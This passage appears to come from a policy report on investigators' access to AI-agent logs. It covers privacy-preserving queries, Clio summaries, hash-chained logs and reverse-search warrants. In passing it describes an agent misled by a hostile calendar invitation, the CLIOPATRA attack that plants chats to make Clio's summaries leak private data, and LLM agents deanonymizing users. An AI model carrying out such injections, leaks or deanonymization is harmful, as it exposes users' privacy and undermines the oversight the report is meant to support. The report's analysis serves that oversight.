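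The matching was strict enough to wrongly accept no more than 10% of people who weren't in the company's records. It still linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75% of people using coding agents and up to about 10% of general chatbot users. Random guessing reached at most 5% and 1%, respectively. The coding figure is rough because it comes from only about 30 people. Replacing identifiers with placeholders or rewriting the prompts in a uniform style did little to prevent matches, probably because people keep returning to the same projects.

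A foreign investigator usually has no such file of earlier conversations, but can use the internet. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous text. The agent identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and people Anthropic had interviewed about their work with AI. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also covers re-identifying people in those interviews.

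A company should therefore be cautious about calling redacted conversations anonymous, and under the GDPR it would often have to treat them as personal data. A binding promise not to identify anyone may protect users more than the redaction does. In the New York case, the 20 million conversations were de-identified and also covered by a protective order.

### Inspection where the log is

The company can also let investigators read the log at its offices, or through a connection to its servers that blocks downloads. American inspectors read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong on roughly these terms. Similarly, a court official can keep custody of a cockpit recorder while a laboratory reads it.

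Letting inspectors read logs without taking copies is the best method for finding out why an agent did something, because they can read a whole transcript and follow up whatever looks odd. But unless they can search the records themselves, they depend on the company to show them the right ones. Their notes are also weaker evidence in court than a copy, and a small team can't read tens of thousands of conversations.

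Transfer rules apply even when someone abroad only reads a log. The European Data Protection Board treats remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, and China's internet regulator counts remote access from abroad as an export. An American inspector who reads the logs in Dublin may avoid a transfer until they take their notes back to the United States, but the Irish company still needs a legal basis for showing anyone the conversations.

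### Sending the question to the data

An investigator can get answers without looking at the log by sending the company questions to run on its own servers. An ordinary database search can answer some questions, such as how often an agent sent attachments outside a customer's firm on a given day. If the answer depends on what people meant, an AI model has to read the text.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The groups received only counts and descriptions of similar conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy,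 but it could not block findings for being unflattering.

Claude's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even when there is little to criticise. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. The researchers could not have checked this without the conversations. They had practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but people use Claude differently.

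The pilot was also slow, which matters more in an emergency than in research. It began in February and used conversations from April and May. It excluded business and API customers, so it would not have covered the Lyon firm. For business customers who adopt the storage system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), an investigator's query would presumably have to run in the customer's own cloud.

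### Clio and automated summaries

The tool used in the pilot is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

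Clio assigned 94% of almost 20,000 invented chats to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is no reason to refuse one. Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation would reveal. For example, it uncovered a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, though none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

Clio is a poor tool for finding one disastrous conversation. If the Lyon agent was the only one to fail that day, Clio would drop the case or merge it into a larger group. It also can't prove that something didn't happen. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 0.002% of which included requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations if the share applies to the whole sample. A regulator would learn that such requests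 were rare, but not what those users were trying to do.

Anthropic's safety staff use a more revealing version. It skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to accounts. An incident investigator would want the same version, which protects privacy much less.

Even protected summaries can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted specially written chats in a local copy of Clio to make its summaries reveal an invented patient's illness. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess. With 100,000 chats, a cautious version of the attack recovered only about 2% of the illnesses but was never wrong when it gave an answer.

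Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, since an outsider wouldn't know a study's period or questions in advance. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's results and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could know these details in advance. Investigations of past incidents are somewhat safer, because nobody can plant chats in a period that has already ended.

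### Tamper-evident logs

An investigator who receives only extracts or results has to trust that nobody has altered the log. Hash chaining makes alterations detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a completely different string, and finding another text with the same string is practically impossible.

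In a hash chain, the software hashes each log entry together with the previous entry's hash:

hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

Hash 2 depends in turn on entry 2 and hash 1, so hash 3 depends on everything before it. If somebody rewrites entry 2, hash 2 and every hash after it change.

A company could still rewrite an entry and recalculate the whole chain. To rule this out, it must give the latest hash to an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the conversations. After an incident, the investigator recalculates the chain and compares the result with the hashes the outsider holds.

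Redaction complicates checking a log entry against its hash, because the investigator no longer has all the text that was hashed. The company can instead hash each part of the entry separately, adding a random number to each part first so that nobody can work out a name by hashing likely ones. It can then withhold the name and supply only its hash.

A valid chain shows that the log hasn't changed since the outsider received the hash. It can't show that the software recorded everything. It also doesn't stop the company from deleting the log, although the outsider's hash would show that the log had existed.

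### An incident with 40,000 conversations

Suppose a Californian company updates its email agent, and for three days the agent sends some attachments to the wrong people. The agent handles 40,000 conversations in that time: 20,000 in France, 12,000 in Canada and 8,000 in Japan. Investigators in the three countries agree on a common set of questions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Conversations examined | What the investigators receive | Evidence lost |
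|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | None; the company sets aside 34,000 | Nothing yet | 6,000 conversations that had expired or that the company never stored |
| Question run on the company's servers | 34,000 | Counts, including 900 flagged conversations | 80 of the 800 real failures, which the search misses; 180 of the flags are false alarms |
| Inspection at the company's office | 1,300, of which the search had flagged 300 | The inspectors' notes | Copies for use in court; the details of the other 600 flagged conversations |
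| Redacted transcripts | 60 | 30 French, 18 Canadian and 12 Japanese transcripts | Names, addresses and any clue in their spelling |
| Full transcripts, with the customers' consent | 5 of those 60 | 5 complete transcripts | Full logs of customers who refuse, perhaps because they were at fault |

The inspectors read 1,000 conversations that the search had not flagged, because otherwise they could not tell what it had missed. They would expect to find two or three failures among them, which would prove the search was incomplete but give only a rough idea of how many failures it had missed.

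Automated summaries could hide a problem that affects only a few conversations. Suppose 12 of the Japanese failures came from a hostile calendar invitation that nobody in France or Canada received. If the company's tool discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the summary would omit that cause. Inspectors who read a third of the flagged conversations would probably see a few of the 12, which is a good reason to use both methods.

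Only 60 transcripts go abroad instead of 40,000, and 55 of them contain no names. The investigators should be able to explain most of the failures, but they can't say anything about the 6,000 missing conversations.

### Which barriers remain

These methods do the most to overcome privacy objections. A count from a large group identifies nobody, though the company still needs a lawful reason to search its users' conversations. The methods also help with confidentiality, because a company can answer a question without revealing its system prompt. If a localization law requires data to stay in a country, the company can run the search there and send only the count abroad.

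Redacting a transcript doesn't exempt it from the Stored Communications Act (SCA). If the Act covers the company, a transcript without names is probably still message content. Disclosing only the number of relevant conversations would be easier to defend.

None of these methods recovers a deleted log or gives a foreign investigator power over the company. Someone still has to order or persuade the company to run the search. A company can refuse to answer a question as easily as it can refuse to hand over a log, as DeepSeek's reply to Italy's regulator showed.

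### Reverse searches

A tool that can find every conversation in which an agent sent a file to the wrong place can also find every user who asked about abortion or a protest. This makes reverse searches possible, in which the authorities start with what someone typed and ask the company who typed it.

The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, from September 2025, was a search of this kind. Homeland Security Investigations was looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web and knew only a username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about exchanges with ChatGPT that had nothing to do with the crimes. One was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

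The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the warrant specified the user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to provide names, IP addresses, session histories and other identifying details for April 2025. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect.

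Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) argues in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that this warrant was properly limited, because one specific prompt with two long, distinctive replies was very unlikely to lead to the wrong person. By contrast, a search for everyone who had looked up the address of a burned house could identify the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza courier. Pfefferkorn worries that later warrants will be broader, and that prosecutors will look for judges who approve them.

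American law has not settled how broad such searches may be. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google, and so need a valid warrant. The police in that case had used a warrant to ask which phones were near a robbery, but the Court did not decide whether such a warrant was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Best Lawyers adds that the ruling concerns location data and doesn't by itself protect chat logs. A foreign user living abroad may have no US constitutional protection in any case.

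Narrow scope is the most important safeguard. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist bulk orders and insist on warrants that rest on probable cause and describe precisely what police may take. A judge could require the company to report how many accounts match before it releases any names. One match for the Sherlock Holmes prompt would justify going further, but 3,000 matches for a question about a protest would not.

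Independent approval means a judge, or another authority outside the investigation, decides whether the search is justified. This protection is weaker if prosecutors can choose the judge. For searches from abroad, the CLOUD Act's requirement to name a specific identifier should exclude broad reverse searches, though a government might argue that a long and unusual prompt is an identifier.

Limits on reuse should stop police from keeping matches that involve innocent users or searching them for other offences. The Second Additional Protocol's ban on incompatible uses is a possible model. Users also need notice, at least once it can no longer harm the investigation, because they can't challenge a search they don't know about. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a gag order that stopped it from telling users.

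Public counts would show whether reverse searches are becoming more common. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. A useful count would list reverse searches separately and give the number of accounts each one exposed, because one search could affect more people than all 71 requests.

Companies can also make reverse searches impossible. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after police requests multiplied. IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026), a notice for a privacy conference, describes a proposed "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations. A company that could not read those conversations could not tell the police who had typed a particular prompt in them, but it also could not check them for signs of a planned attack.
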